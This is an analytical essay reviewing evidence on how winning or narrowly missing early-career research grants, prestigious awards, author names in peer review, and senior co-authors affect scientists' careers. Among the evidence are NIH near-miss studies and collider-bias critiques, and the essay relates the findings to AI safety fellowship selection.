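Ghirelli and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, which compares how winners' and losers' records changed after the decision. This let them include applicants far above the funding line. Nine years later, winners had pulled ahead on several measures of output, but the gains came from the top-ranked winners. Winners near the line again gained only in EU grants.

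They attribute the top-ranked winners' gains to the grant because winners and losers had been on similar paths before it. However, the reviewers had read the proposals and may have given the highest ranks to people who were about to do their best work and might have pulled ahead anyway. This makes the result for top-ranked winners weaker evidence than the result at the funding line.

### How far these results apply

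The Dutch and ERC results at the funding cutoff apply only to close decisions. Luck matters most in those decisions, which is one argument for partial lotteries. An outstanding applicant might recover quickly from a rejection, or might gain more from the money than a borderline one, as the ERC's top-ranked winners perhaps did.

The size of the effect probably also depends on what other funding people can get. Bol and colleagues counted only money from NWO and the ERC, so if near misses found other funders, as they seem to have done in the ERC study, the true gap in research money is smaller than €180,000. This wouldn't affect the professorship result. Ghirelli and colleagues also review studies from Chile, Argentina and the former Soviet Union, where scientists had few alternatives and grants led to one or two additional papers per person. AI safety also depends heavily on a few funders,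 so a rejection there may do more harm than it would in a large American discipline.

This evidence comes from one country, the Netherlands, where a Veni may carry unusual weight. Erasmus Magazine's *NWO survey on talent grants causes unrest among young researchers* (2022) reports that NWO has said its grants should matter less for individual careers and that universities should take more responsibility for them. The effect isn't only Dutch, though, since the Research on Research Institute found a smaller one across six funders (*Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science funding holds true*).

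The biggest difference from AI safety is the award itself. A Veni is worth €250,000, while the stipend for a twelve-week MATS fellowship is about $18,000, plus housing and computing. A fellowship can't pay for years of research time, so the money alone should have less effect. But it does provide a mentor, and it could provide as much status as a Veni if AI safety employers recognise the name.

NWO also runs a shorter grant, the Rubicon, which pays for one or two years of research abroad after the doctorate (Cursor, *Is the Rubicon grant helping launch junior researchers?*). It is closer in length to a fellowship, though still much longer. Non, van Honk and colleagues (2022), in *Getting off to a flying start?*, found that it had no significant effect on publications, citations, the number of co-authors or the chance of leaving academia. This doesn't settle whether short awards lead to further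 ones, because Veni winners went on to get more grants even though the Veni didn't raise publications or citations either.

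## Narrowly missing an early grant

Dutch researchers who narrowly missed a Veni grant won less money afterwards than those who narrowly won one, partly because many of them never applied for the next grant. In the United States, junior scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant were more likely to drop out of the NIH system than those who narrowly won, but the ones who stayed went on to write more highly cited papers. Rejection may have made some of them better researchers, though the same pattern would appear without anyone improving if rejected people whose work was going badly stopped applying. Researchers still disagree about which explanation is right. Most of the evidence comes from comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off, and all of it concerns academic scientists.

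### The NIH near misses

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studies people who applied for an R01 between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first application. Review panels scored each proposal from 100 (best) to 500. Among applicants within five points of the funding line, the paper compares 561 narrow winners, whose grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, with 623 near misses. Before the decision, the two groups looked alike on all ten characteristics it checked, including their earlier papers, their citations and how long they had been publishing.

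The funding cutoff varied by year and panel, so the team defined it as the third-worst funded score in each panel each year. NIH panels also reject about half of all applications without scoring them, so even the near misses were in the better half. The results therefore provide little evidence about applicants who fell further short.

Near misses, who had years of training and a record of published research, were more likely than narrow winners to disappear from the NIH system. Wang and colleagues counted someone as active if they later applied for or received any NIH grant. The share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower among near misses a year after the decision, and 11.8 points lower after seven years. Their regression estimated the effect of one near miss as a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years.

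Among those who stayed, the two groups published about the same number of papers over ten years. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, meaning they were in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. The near misses' papers also drew about a fifth more citations in those years and about a tenth more in the next five. The near misses had roughly $0.3 million less NIH money per person in the first five years, but this gap disappeared in the second five.

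The reported p-value for the difference in hit papers is below 0.001, but this overstates the certainty. The test treats every paper as a separate observation, and papers by the same person tend to do well or badly together. Near misses had about two more hits per person than narrow winners over ten years, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.107). The regression, which accounts for the correlation between papers by the same person, still favoured the near misses on both the chance of a hit (p = 0.041) and citations per paper (p = 0.046).

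### Whether the weaker near misses simply left

Rejection could drive out the least able or least determined near misses, leaving a group that is stronger on average than the narrow winners, who had less reason to leave. Wang and colleagues call this the screening hypothesis and tested it in several ways.

They first compared the earlier records of the people who stayed. The near misses' records were no better than the narrow winners', although in both groups the leavers had weaker records than the stayers. This is evidence that rejection did not filter people much on ability they had already shown. It can't rule out filtering on what happened next, such as whether someone's first few papers after the rejection did well.

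The team calls its second check conservative removal. Because more near misses than narrow winners had left, the team deleted enough narrow winners to make both groups shrink by the same proportion. They chose the winners who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, since these people lowered the winners' hit rate the most. If screening explained the whole gap, the remaining winners should have caught up. They did improve, but the near misses still had a higher hit rate and more citations per paper. The difference in hits per person was no longer statistically significant in the regression.

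Complacency among the winners could also explain the gap. To test this, the team compared the near misses with clear winners, who had scored 10 to 20 points better than the funding line. In the three years before applying, the clear winners had published more hits than the near misses (2.3 each, against 1.7), and their papers had drawn 13% more citations. Over the next ten years, after another round of conservative removal, the two groups performed about equally well. The near misses seem to have caught up with people who had started ahead of them, although this comparison also leaves out everyone who dropped out.

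The team looked for anything the near misses had done differently. They did not write more novel papers or find more eminent co-authors, and they changed institutions about as often as the winners (40% against 42%). There were weak signs that they had moved towards fashionable topics, but controlling for this did not shrink the gap. The team could not test the remaining explanations, such as greater effort, with their data. In Kellogg Insight's *Early Career Failures Can Make You Stronger in the Long Run* (2019), Dashun Wang joked that perhaps all the near misses had started getting up half an hour earlier. His co-author Benjamin Jones found it "surprising and inspiring" that people could come out of a loss better for it. The paper is more cautious and warns against using the finding to justify putting obstacles in the way of junior scientists, because people can only benefit from a setback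 if they survive it.

### The replication at six funders

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, tested the Dutch and NIH findings on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes. Three of the six funders were Canadian, and the others were in Austria, Luxembourg and Britain.

Among all applicants for an early-career grant, 26% of the winners later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of the losers. Among only the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to each funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. The paper gives the causal effect as "about 3 percentage points" rather than 2, presumably because the unrounded figures are slightly further apart. Winning the early grant therefore accounts for only about a fifth to a quarter of the 11-point gap. The rest seems to mostly reflect differences between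 the applicants, either in ability or in whatever else appeals to the funder both times.

Even the small effect is uncertain. The paper reports p = 0.087, which here means that the team's statistical model gives about a 9% chance that the true difference runs the other way. The comparison near the funding line covers 1,699 applicants, while the full comparison covers 40,369.

Results also varied a lot between funders. Near the funding line in Luxembourg, 46% of winners and 14% of losers won a later grant, perhaps partly because the funder encourages follow-up applications. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, 50% of losers won a later grant, compared to 38% of winners. Traag and colleagues suggest this may be partly because that funder gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants it turns down. At most individual funders, the difference was too small to distinguish from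 chance. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which ran the study, announced that it had found the Matthew effect across all funders and countries, but the results were less consistent than that.

Two features of the data could make the effect look bigger than it is. Most of these funders do not follow their reviewers' scores strictly, so a panel may have picked a narrow winner for qualities that would also impress the next panel. The team also could not follow people from one funder to another, so a rejected applicant who won a large grant elsewhere is counted as having won no later grant.

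To find out how early funding helps, Traag and colleagues built a model in which citations and review scores are imperfect measures of each applicant's hidden quality. The model estimates what previous funding adds for people of the same quality. An average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after a win and a 29% chance after a loss. Review scores fell very slightly after a win, though under some assumptions they rose.

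The difference in applications is large enough to explain the whole effect near the line. If winners and losers were equally likely to succeed once they applied, raising the losers' reapplication rate from 29% to 36% would lift their 18% to about 22%, slightly above the winners' 20%. This check is rough because the 29% and 36% are for average applicants, not those near the line.

In the Netherlands, by contrast, narrow winners also did better than near misses when both applied. One possible reason, which Wang and colleagues point out, is that Dutch committees treated earlier grants as a criterion of merit in later competitions. This would help previous winners even if reviewers had no bias. How much reviewers favour previous winners may therefore depend heavily on what a funder asks them to consider.

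### How collider bias could produce the gain from failure

The replication also found the apparent benefit of rejection. Among applicants near the funding line who applied again, those rejected the first time were cited 6.35 times as much as the average for their field and year between the two applications, compared with 3.90 times for the narrow winners. But Traag and colleagues argue that this difference probably comes from collider bias.

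A collider is something that two other things both influence. Here, whether a person reapplies may depend on both whether they won the first grant and how well their work has gone since. If researchers study only the people who reapplied, winning and doing good work can appear to be linked even when neither affects the other.

Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses, and the grant has no effect on anyone's work. In each group, 40 people have a good five years and their papers average 20 citations, while the other 60 have a poor five years and average 10. Both groups therefore average 14 citations.

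Half the winners apply for another grant, regardless of how their work has gone, so 20 of these applicants did well and 30 did not. The near misses are warier because they have already been turned down once, so 36 of the 40 who did well apply again, but only 4 of the other 60 do.

| Whose papers count | Near misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who first applied | 14 citations (40 did well, 60 did not) | 14 citations (40 did well, 60 did not) |
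| Only those who reapplied | 19 citations (36 did well, 4 did not) | 14 citations (20 did well, 30 did not) |
| Those who reapplied, after conservative removal | 19 citations (36 did well, 4 did not) | 15 citations (20 did well, 20 did not) |

A researcher who looked only at the second row would conclude that rejection had improved people's work by more than a third. Conservative removal, which drops the ten least-cited winners so that both groups have 40 people, doesn't fix this. The near misses still lead by four citations because the comparison leaves out the 20 strong winners who never reapplied.

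Traag and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which citations depended only on quality, never on funding. The rejected applicants who applied again still looked better than the winners who did. In its summary of the study, RoRI gives the same explanation, that people who lose the first time are more likely to try again if their research goes well in the meantime.

However, the removal step would work if winning never made anyone less likely to reapply. Every near miss who reapplied would then also have reapplied as a winner, and dropping the weakest winners would give the winners the most favorable comparison possible. In the example above, at least 16 of the near misses who did well and reapplied would not have reapplied if they had won. That could happen in practice, because someone with five years of funding may not need to apply while someone without it has to. It is quite plausible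 in the replication, which looked at people who applied for a later grant exactly five years after the first. It is less plausible at the NIH, where a single application at any later date counted as staying active. The critique of conservative removal is therefore correct in principle but probably weaker against the original study than against the replication's own data.

The regression in the NIH study also has this problem. The groups on either side of the line are only sure to be comparable if they include everyone who applied, so dropping the people who left may make them differ.

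Studies of whether reviewers can spot good proposals have a similar selection problem. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) explains that researchers can only see results for projects that won funding. Low-scoring projects get into that group when a funder makes an exception for them, and those exceptions are not a random sample. Checking whether better-scored grants earned more citations is therefore not a valid test of the scores. Organisers of AI safety fellowships have the same problem when they judge rejected applicants by the ones who come back.

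### What counts for and against a real benefit

Several of the replication's results fit collider bias better than a real benefit. When Traag and colleagues counted everyone near the line, including those who never reapplied, they found no clear difference in citations after the first decision. Among people who reapplied, the near misses had been cited slightly more than the narrow winners before the first decision (4.79 versus 4.24 times the average). That difference was not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if stronger losers were more likely to reapply. When the team used a ten-year window, as the NIH study had, the benefit did not appear at any funder.

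eLife published *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* with three reviews, and the version on its site in August 2026 was still the unrevised preprint. One reviewer thought the study was not critical enough of the setback effect, since the supplementary data suggested that a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, was driving it. Another wanted to see the ten-year results in full. That reviewer also suggested that winners might be cited less because many early-career awards require people to start a new line of research, which takes time to attract attention. If so, the grant would lower citations for a while and rejection would have no effect. That seems less likely at the NIH, where Wang and colleagues found no sign that winners and near misses differed in how far they moved from their earlier topics.

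The reviewers also had doubts about the model. One said it omits factors such as the rise of new fields and funders' decisions to favour them. Another questioned the assumption that a few researchers are far better than everyone else, and asked why the Austrian results went the other way. The model is the least useful part of the study for this question because its estimated effect of funding on later citations switches from positive to negative depending on how closely one assumes citations track quality.

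The best evidence on the other side is in the original NIH study. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis on everyone who had published at least one paper after the decision, whether or not they applied to the NIH again, and the near misses still did better. This removes the filter that Traag and colleagues worry about most, but not every filter. People who gave up research after a rejection may not have published anything, and those who published only once or twice hardly affect an average taken over papers.

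The replication's comparison of all applicants also does not rule out a benefit from rejection. Only about 29% of rejected applicants had reapplied within five years. If rejection improved only their work, the average effect across all rejected applicants would be less than a third as large, and a study of 1,699 people could easily miss it. If rejection also disrupted the work of some who did not reapply, the two effects might cancel out.

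Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, avoided the reapplication filter in another way. They followed 814 people who had reached the last stage of selection for early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016, of whom 408 won. They used a form of matched comparison, weighting the applicants so that winners and losers had similar ages, publications and earlier funding. The winners went on to receive more research income, but the two groups' publications and citations did not differ significantly overall, and the losers showed no sign of having benefited from losing.

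Women who won the award were cited about a quarter of a standard deviation more than women who lost, the opposite of a gain from failure. Stavropoulou and Viney found no significant difference among the men, but the effect may not differ between men and women. Of the 24 women they interviewed, 14 had taken maternity leave during the award, and the women praised its protected time and maternity policies.

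The study excluded 45 of the 451 unsuccessful finalists because they had won an early-career award from another funder. These were probably among the strongest rejected applicants, so leaving them out would make rejection look worse than it was. It also compared all the finalists instead of just those near the cut-off, so winners may have been better in ways that the weighting missed. The study is therefore weaker evidence than a cut-off comparison would be.

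Selection seems more likely than not to explain most of the apparent gain from failure. The NIH result is still hard to dismiss completely, because it held in a version of the analysis that did not depend on who reapplied. Under either explanation, selectors can reasonably treat a rejected applicant who returns with good work as a strong candidate, since they are judging the person who returned. They have much less reason to believe that rejecting someone will help that person.

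### How many people a rejection drives out

The evidence on leaving is firmer, because researchers can measure it for everyone who applied, which avoids collider bias. At both the NIH and the six other funders, people who lost were less likely to apply again. The gap at the six funders was 7 percentage points over five years for an average applicant, and the gap in leaving the NIH system after a near miss was about 11 or 12 points. These measure slightly different things, so the difference between them may not mean much.

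Kellogg Insight treats leaving the NIH system as a good indication that someone has stopped pursuing a research career, but the person could also have moved to a company, found another funder, or joined a colleague's laboratory and worked on that colleague's grants. One of the eLife reviewers suggested, on anecdotal evidence, that some people take a single rejection to mean that the whole agency dislikes their work, when a different set of reviewers would probably judge the next application.

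Losing funding also seems to push out people who did not write the application. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) compares staff in laboratories whose R01 funding lapsed with staff in continuously funded ones, and concludes that the gaps led some people to leave science. The results barely changed when the analysis allowed for how often a laboratory had to resubmit its application, a rough measure of how reviewers had rated it. This suggests that the departures were not simply due to weaker laboratories being more likely to lose both grants and staff. Wang and colleagues also cite Ganguli's study of a grant programme for scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed, which found that winning a grant significantly reduced the chance of leaving science.

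The NIH data suggest that the people driven out by a rejection mostly weren't weaker than those who stayed. If they had been, losing them might have done the field little harm. Near misses and narrow winners started with similar records. More of the near misses left, but those who stayed still had similar earlier records to the narrow winners who stayed. This implies that the extra people who left because of the rejection had been about as good on paper as those who remained. There were only about 75 of them, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

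## The effect of status on its own

A grant gives its winner money, time and status together, so the grant studies can't show what status does by itself. To isolate status, some researchers track citations to a scientist's old papers after a prestigious award, and others show reviewers the same work with and without its author's name. Awards seem to raise citations to old papers only modestly, while seeing the author's name can change reviewers' verdicts a great deal. Most of this evidence is causal, but it comes from academic science and internet engineering, not AI safety.

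### Why old papers make a good test

An award can't change the papers its winner has already published, so researchers can use those papers to isolate the effect of status. Papers the winner writes afterwards are a much worse test, because the award may have paid for better equipment or attracted better students.

In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) applied this test to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation that funds biomedical research. HHMI appoints established scientists as investigators for five years and usually renews them at least once. Investigators stay at their own universities, receive large research budgets, and may add "& HHMI" to their affiliation, which reminds readers of their standing whenever they publish.

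The team compared 424 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1984 and 2003 with 2,375 scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. They tried to match each paper that an HHMI investigator had published before the appointment with a comparison scientist's paper from the same journal and year. The two papers also had to have about the same number of authors, with the scientist in the same position on the author list. Among the candidates, the team picked the paper whose yearly citations up to the appointment had followed the most similar path. They found matches for 3,636 of the investigators' 7,469 earlier papers. They ignored citations by a paper's own authors.

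They also tried the more usual approach of comparing papers that scientists wrote after one of them had won. The investigators' new papers drew about 10 more citations each than papers by scientists with similar records, a lead of 12%. When the team also required both papers to be from the same journal, the lead shrank by more than a third. So part of the lead probably came from better work rather than status. But editors at the best journals may also have favoured the investigators, in which case the stricter comparison removes some of the real effect of status.

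### What HHMI appointments did for earlier papers

Across all the pairs, the investigators' papers had a small citation gain in the first year after the appointment, which then slowly faded. Azoulay and colleagues' averages imply that an investigator's earlier paper drew about 40 citations in the ten years after the appointment, while its twin drew about 36, a difference of 11%. MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* gives 12% for the published version of the study.

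Most of the gain went to papers published the year before the appointment. They received about three extra citations in the following year and 24 extra over ten years, compared with an average of 68 for the twins. The team calculated that this would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile, which they considered relatively small but meaningful. Papers two or more years old had no visible gain in the team's graphs, although a regression showed some gain for older papers, most clearly those five years old.

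The team then split the newest papers in several ways, each time at the median, to see where the gain was largest.

| How the team split the papers | Group that gained more | Group that gained less |
|---|---|---|
| Journal's citation impact | Lower-impact journals: 2.6 extra citations a year | Higher-impact journals: 1.3 |
| Age of the paper's topics | Newer topics: 2.3 | Older topics: 0.8 (could be chance) |
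| Where its references came from | More from other fields: 3.5 | More from its own field: 0.9 (could be chance) |
| Author's earlier citations | Less-cited authors: 2.9 | More-cited authors: 0.3 |
| Author's age | Younger: 5.2 | Older: 1.6 |

These splits fit the idea that people rely on an author's status when they can't easily judge the work. A paper in a famous journal already has the journal's approval, and a well-known author has less to gain from another honour. But the five rows aren't independent evidence, because they all use the same 549 pairs of papers by 247 scientists, and the splits overlap (younger scientists usually have fewer citations, for example).

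Another possible explanation is that the committee that chooses HHMI investigators may be able to tell that an unusual new paper by a young scientist is important before citations show it. Almost all of the committee's members belong to the US National Academy of Sciences. The investigator's paper would then pull ahead of its twin because it was better, even though the two looked equally good when they were matched. Matching on past citations protects against this for a paper that is five years old, but hardly at all for one that is a few months old and has had little time to be cited. Almost all of the gain is in the newest papers, so some of it could come from the committee choosing more able scientists.

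Papers by academy members or earlier HHMI investigators supplied only about an eighth of the extra citations, so the gain did not come mainly from committee members citing the papers they had just read.

The study may also understate what status can do. The comparison scientists were already successful, averaging about 5,800 career citations against 6,300 for the new investigators. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the same honour might do much more for someone with less status to begin with. By design, the study also leaves out any gains from money, students and facilities, which they call the main way that advantages accumulate.

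### Nobel Prizes and the scientists nearby

Nobel Prizes raise status more than any other award in science, but simply comparing a laureate's citations before and after the prize would be misleading. Farys and Wolbring (2017) explain why in *Matched Control Groups for Modeling Events in Citation Data*. Citations in general have grown over time, databases have come to cover more journals, and each paper has its own citation cycle. Prize committees also choose people whose work is already doing well. A laureate's citations might therefore have risen without the prize.

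In a later study, *Matthew Effects in Science and the Serial Diffusion of Ideas*, Farys and Wolbring (2021) used citation records from 1900 to 2011 to examine the effect of the Nobel Prize. They combined several matching techniques to build a comparison group and found clear evidence that the prize raised citations to the laureates' work, especially to papers from the five years before the award. Scientists in the laureate's own field responded most. As in the HHMI study, recent work gained most, although here the gain reached somewhat older papers.

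They also tested whether the attention spreads to the work a laureate had built on, and found that papers the future laureates had cited got no extra attention after the award.

Scientists working on similar topics may lose citations when a peer gains status. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, in *Status Spillovers*, used keywords assigned by outside experts to identify papers closely related to the work of future HHMI investigators. On average, citations to these papers fell substantially after the investigator's appointment. The most obvious explanation is that people who need one reference for a point now choose the investigator's paper over an equally suitable one by someone else.

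If some of the twins in the HHMI study were neighbours of a new investigator's work, their citations would have fallen, and the gap between the two groups would overstate what the investigators gained. The gap would still correctly measure how far apart the groups had moved.

A big discovery may also raise interest in a scientist's earlier work, before any prize. *How citation boosts promote scientific paradigm shifts and Nobel Prizes* (2011) found that landmark papers by laureates and other famous scientists raised the citation rates of their earlier papers. A landmark paper may show people why the earlier work was important, so its publication is not a prestige shock. But the result does suggest caution about Sinatra and colleagues' finding that papers written after a scientist's biggest hit do no better than those written before it. If a hit also raises citations to the earlier papers,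 comparing the two groups would miss part of its effect.

Awards seem to cluster in time. *Awards Before and After the Nobel Prize* (2013) counted the awards that laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1901 to 1980 received in the 50 years before and after their Nobel. The yearly number rose until the year of the prize and then fell sharply. The rise could mean that awards lead to more awards, or that committees were independently recognising the same good work. The fall is harder to explain by ability, since the laureates still had their past achievements. Perhaps other committees thought laureates no longer needed another prize.

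### Experiments with authors' names

Bucchi's *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect* recounts how a committee of British experts turned down a funding request from the chemist Harold Kroto in 1996. Two hours later, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced that he had won a Nobel Prize, and the committee reversed its decision. The proposal hadn't changed, but the committee had learned both that Kroto was now famous and that other experts rated his earlier research very highly, so his new status may not be the only reason for the reversal. Experiments that change the name on a piece of work avoid some of this ambiguity because they can compare many reviewers who see the same work at the same time.

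Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) studied an accidental experiment at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. When the group announced newly submitted proposals, it sometimes replaced some of the authors' names with "et al.", more or less at random. According to Azoulay and colleagues, people were less likely to download a proposal when "et al." hid a high-status author than when it hid a low-status one.

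Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, report that the same thing happened with publication, and that names explained up to three-quarters of the difference in publication rates between authors. If well-known authors got 20 percentage points more of their proposals published than unknown authors did, up to 15 of those points would come from people seeing the name. The remaining 5 or more would presumably come from some of the well-known authors writing better proposals. The result for downloads suggests that names have their effect partly by influencing what people open.

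The most striking experiment, *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), used a single finance manuscript that two of the researchers had written together. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Both worked at Chapman University in California, so their affiliation didn't distinguish them. The manuscript wasn't online, so reviewers couldn't look up who had written it.

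The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a paper by Smith and Inoua and received 534 reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. In the main comparison, the invitations named no author, so the names couldn't affect who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revisions |
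|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua (little known) | 65% | 10% |
| No name | 48% | 24% |
| Vernon Smith (Nobel laureate) | 23% | 59% |

These differences could decide whether a paper is published. Suppose an editor asks two reviewers, who judge the paper independently, and turns it down if either recommends rejection. The paper would pass the first round 12% of the time under Inoua's name, 27% with no name and 60% under Smith's. At this journal, a paper that passed the first round had a 93% chance of publication.

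Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, and even that the figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author makes every part of the work seem better. Reviewers had no obvious reason to flatter Smith, because he would never learn who they were.

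Reviewers may have had good reason to trust the laureate more, since they can't check everything in a paper, and someone with a long record of sound work is less likely to have made a hidden mistake. But that is a weak reason to rate a table more highly when they can examine it themselves. The experiment also tested only one manuscript, and reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject it. A name probably matters less when a paper is obviously excellent or bad.

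In another part of the experiment, some invitations to review the paper named one of its authors. About 39% of the people who replied accepted when the invitation named Smith, compared with 29% when it named Inoua and 31% when it named no one. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua judged the paper less harshly than those who learned his name later. His disadvantage compared with an anonymous paper was then no longer statistically significant, although Smith's advantage remained.

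### Studies with many papers

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran a similar experiment on real submissions to a computer science conference, showing authors' names and affiliations to some reviewers but not others. *The present and future of peer review* reports that the reviewers who saw them were significantly more likely to recommend accepting papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. Both groups judged the same submissions, so the difference can't come from famous authors writing better papers.

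A comparison across conferences gives weaker evidence of the same effect. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 leading computer science conferences. People new to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers where reviewers could see authors' names, after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. But conferences that hide names may differ in other ways, such as trying harder to attract newcomers.

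Smirnova and colleagues studied what happened when IOP Publishing encouraged, but did not require, authors to remove their names from manuscripts. The publisher introduced the policy at different times across 57 physical science journals, so the team could compare journals that had adopted it with those that hadn't yet. They had data on 156,015 submissions. For first authors with no citations, the policy raised positive reviews by 2.4% and acceptances by 5.6%. For authors with 1 to 100 citations, positive reviews fell by 1.8% and acceptances by 4.6%. The falls for authors with more citations were smaller and could be due to chance.

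These effects are small partly because many authors kept their names on their papers. If, for example, a quarter of the unknown authors removed their names and only they benefited, an average gain of 5.6% across the whole group would mean a gain of about 22% for those who did. But the comparison is between authors with no citations and other working physicists, few of whom are as famous as Vernon Smith.

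An earlier trial at Nature Publishing Group had no comparison of this kind, so it is hard to tell from its results whether hiding names hurts authors. Authors could choose anonymous review at 25 journals, and 12% did. The journals accepted 25% of the anonymous papers and 44% of the others. But 13% of authors from the least prestigious institutions chose anonymity, compared to 4% from the most prestigious, so the two groups of papers probably differed from the start.

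Not every experiment has found a large effect. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied whether the author seemed to work in a high-status country or at a high-status university. They found only weak evidence that either one affected the ratings. The raters knew that nobody's career depended on their answers, so they may have behaved differently from real reviewers. People probably also infer less from a university's name than from a Nobel laureate's.

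### Why reviewers respond more than readers

The reviewers in the finance experiment seem to have responded far more strongly than the readers who cited HHMI investigators. Part of the difference arises because a recommendation to reject is a yes-or-no decision, so a moderate change in how good a paper seems can change many reviewers' recommendations. If reviewers' impressions of the manuscript followed a bell curve, the rejection rates would mean that Smith's name improved the average impression by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with no name, and that Inoua's lowered it by about 0.4. On the same scale, moving from the 72nd to the 81st percentile of citations is a gain of about 0.3. The HHMI effect for the newest papers is therefore roughly two-fifths of the advantage that Smith's name gave, and about a quarter of the gap between Smith and Inoua, while for older papers it is close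 to zero.

The rest of the difference makes sense given who was compared and when. HHMI investigators were already prominent and became slightly more so, while the finance reviewers saw the name of either a laureate or a little-known researcher. The papers in the HHMI study had also already passed peer review. Their readers could see which journal had accepted them and often how other scientists had responded to them, information that reviewers of a new manuscript don't have.

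Reviewers also often disagree with each other. *The role of author identities in peer review*, a study of a theoretical computer science conference, cites several experiments in which reviewers often disagreed about which paper was better, and others in which co-authors disagreed about their own papers. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, examined 52 published experiments in working peer review systems and concluded that reviewers are better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. An author's name can matter most among submissions that reviewers can't otherwise tell apart.

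Boudreau also concludes that experiments in peer review often change what people do, such as whether they agree to take part, without changing their judgements much. He allows that judgements respond to who evaluates and what information stands out. An author's name on the first page stands out, so the finance result fits his conclusion, although the effect is unusually large.

A selector who reads an application from an unknown person is in much the same position as the finance reviewers, since the work is new, few others have judged it, and the decision is yes or no. The comparison between Inoua's name and no name is the most relevant part of that experiment, because nearly everyone who applies for a first fellowship is unknown. Reviewers rejected the paper 17 percentage points more often when it carried his name than when it carried no name. Those who chose to read his paper were more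 generous, but this wouldn't help most applicants much, because selectors usually have to read whatever applications arrive.

Most fellowship applicants, however, are equally unknown, so a selector is more likely to notice a previous programme, employer or referee they recognise. Those signals are probably weaker than a laureate's name, and the weak result from the abstracts suggests that some of them could have very little effect. It is also more reasonable to consider them when choosing a person than when judging a manuscript. A selector is trying to predict how someone will do over the next few months, and their past record helps with that, whereas the finance reviewers only had to judge the paper in front of them.

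The HHMI results suggest that status mattered most where quality was hard to judge. If the same is true of applications, a selector who sets a good work test should be less influenced by whether they recognise the names on a CV.

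## Advisers and senior co-authors

The best-known names on a junior researcher's CV usually belong to people they have worked with. Scientists who trained under eminent advisers, or published with eminent co-authors early on, tend to do better than their peers for decades. But eminent scientists choose whom they work with, so some of that lead probably comes from their picking abler people. Two studies avoid much of this problem by using events unrelated to the affected scientists' ability: the Nazi government's dismissal of mathematics professors and the sudden deaths of leading biomedical researchers. The other evidence comes from matched comparisons and descriptive data. All the evidence concerns academic scientists.

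### Skill, topics, credit and introductions

A senior researcher can help a junior one in at least four ways. They can teach skills, such as how to choose a problem or notice that an experiment is flawed. They can suggest a topic that is about to become important. Association with them can lead reviewers to think more highly of the junior person's work. And they can recommend the junior person for jobs or bring them into new projects.

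The first two improve the research itself. Credit by association is the Matthew effect in the narrow sense. Introductions can help either the best candidate or the best-connected one get a job.

| Kind of help | Where the gain should appear | What should make it shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Later papers on new topics, without the senior person, even when reviewers can't see names | Very little, because the junior person keeps it |
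| Topics | Papers close to the senior person's own work | Moving to another subject |
| Credit by association | Anywhere that people can see the connection | Hiding names |
| Introductions | Jobs, invitations and new co-authors | The senior person dying or losing influence |

An ideal study of credit by association would track citations to a former student's old papers after a sudden change in the adviser's prestige. To study skill, researchers could ask reviewers to judge the student's later work with the names removed. Most studies have only publication records, which can suggest that a senior person mattered but seldom show how.

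### The chaperone effect

Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018), in *The Chaperone Effect in Scientific Publishing*, took up a common question among scientists, whether you can publish in Nature without having published there before. They analysed 6.1 million papers from 386 journals between 1960 and 2012, and assumed that the last-named author had led the project, as is usual in many fields. They called a last author "new" if they had never published in that journal, "chaperoned" if they had appeared there only as a junior co-author, and "established" if they had already been a last author there.

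The researchers first divided the number of chaperoned last authors by the number of new ones. This ratio partly depends on how many authors papers have, because longer author lists make it more likely that people have appeared on a paper before they lead one. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the order of the names on every paper, recalculated the ratio, and divided the real ratio by the shuffled one.

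Suppose a journal has 30 chaperoned last authors for every 40 new ones, a ratio of 0.75. If shuffling the names gives 25 for every 50, or 0.5, the chaperone effect is 0.75 divided by 0.5, or 1.5. Any value above 1 means that serving as a junior co-author first is more common than it would be if the names were in random order.

| Journals | Average chaperone effect |
|---|---|
| Nature, Science and PNAS | 1.68 |
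| Biology | 1.41 |
| Medicine | 1.21 |
| Chemistry | 1.01 |
| Physics | 0.91 |
| Mathematics | 0.73 |

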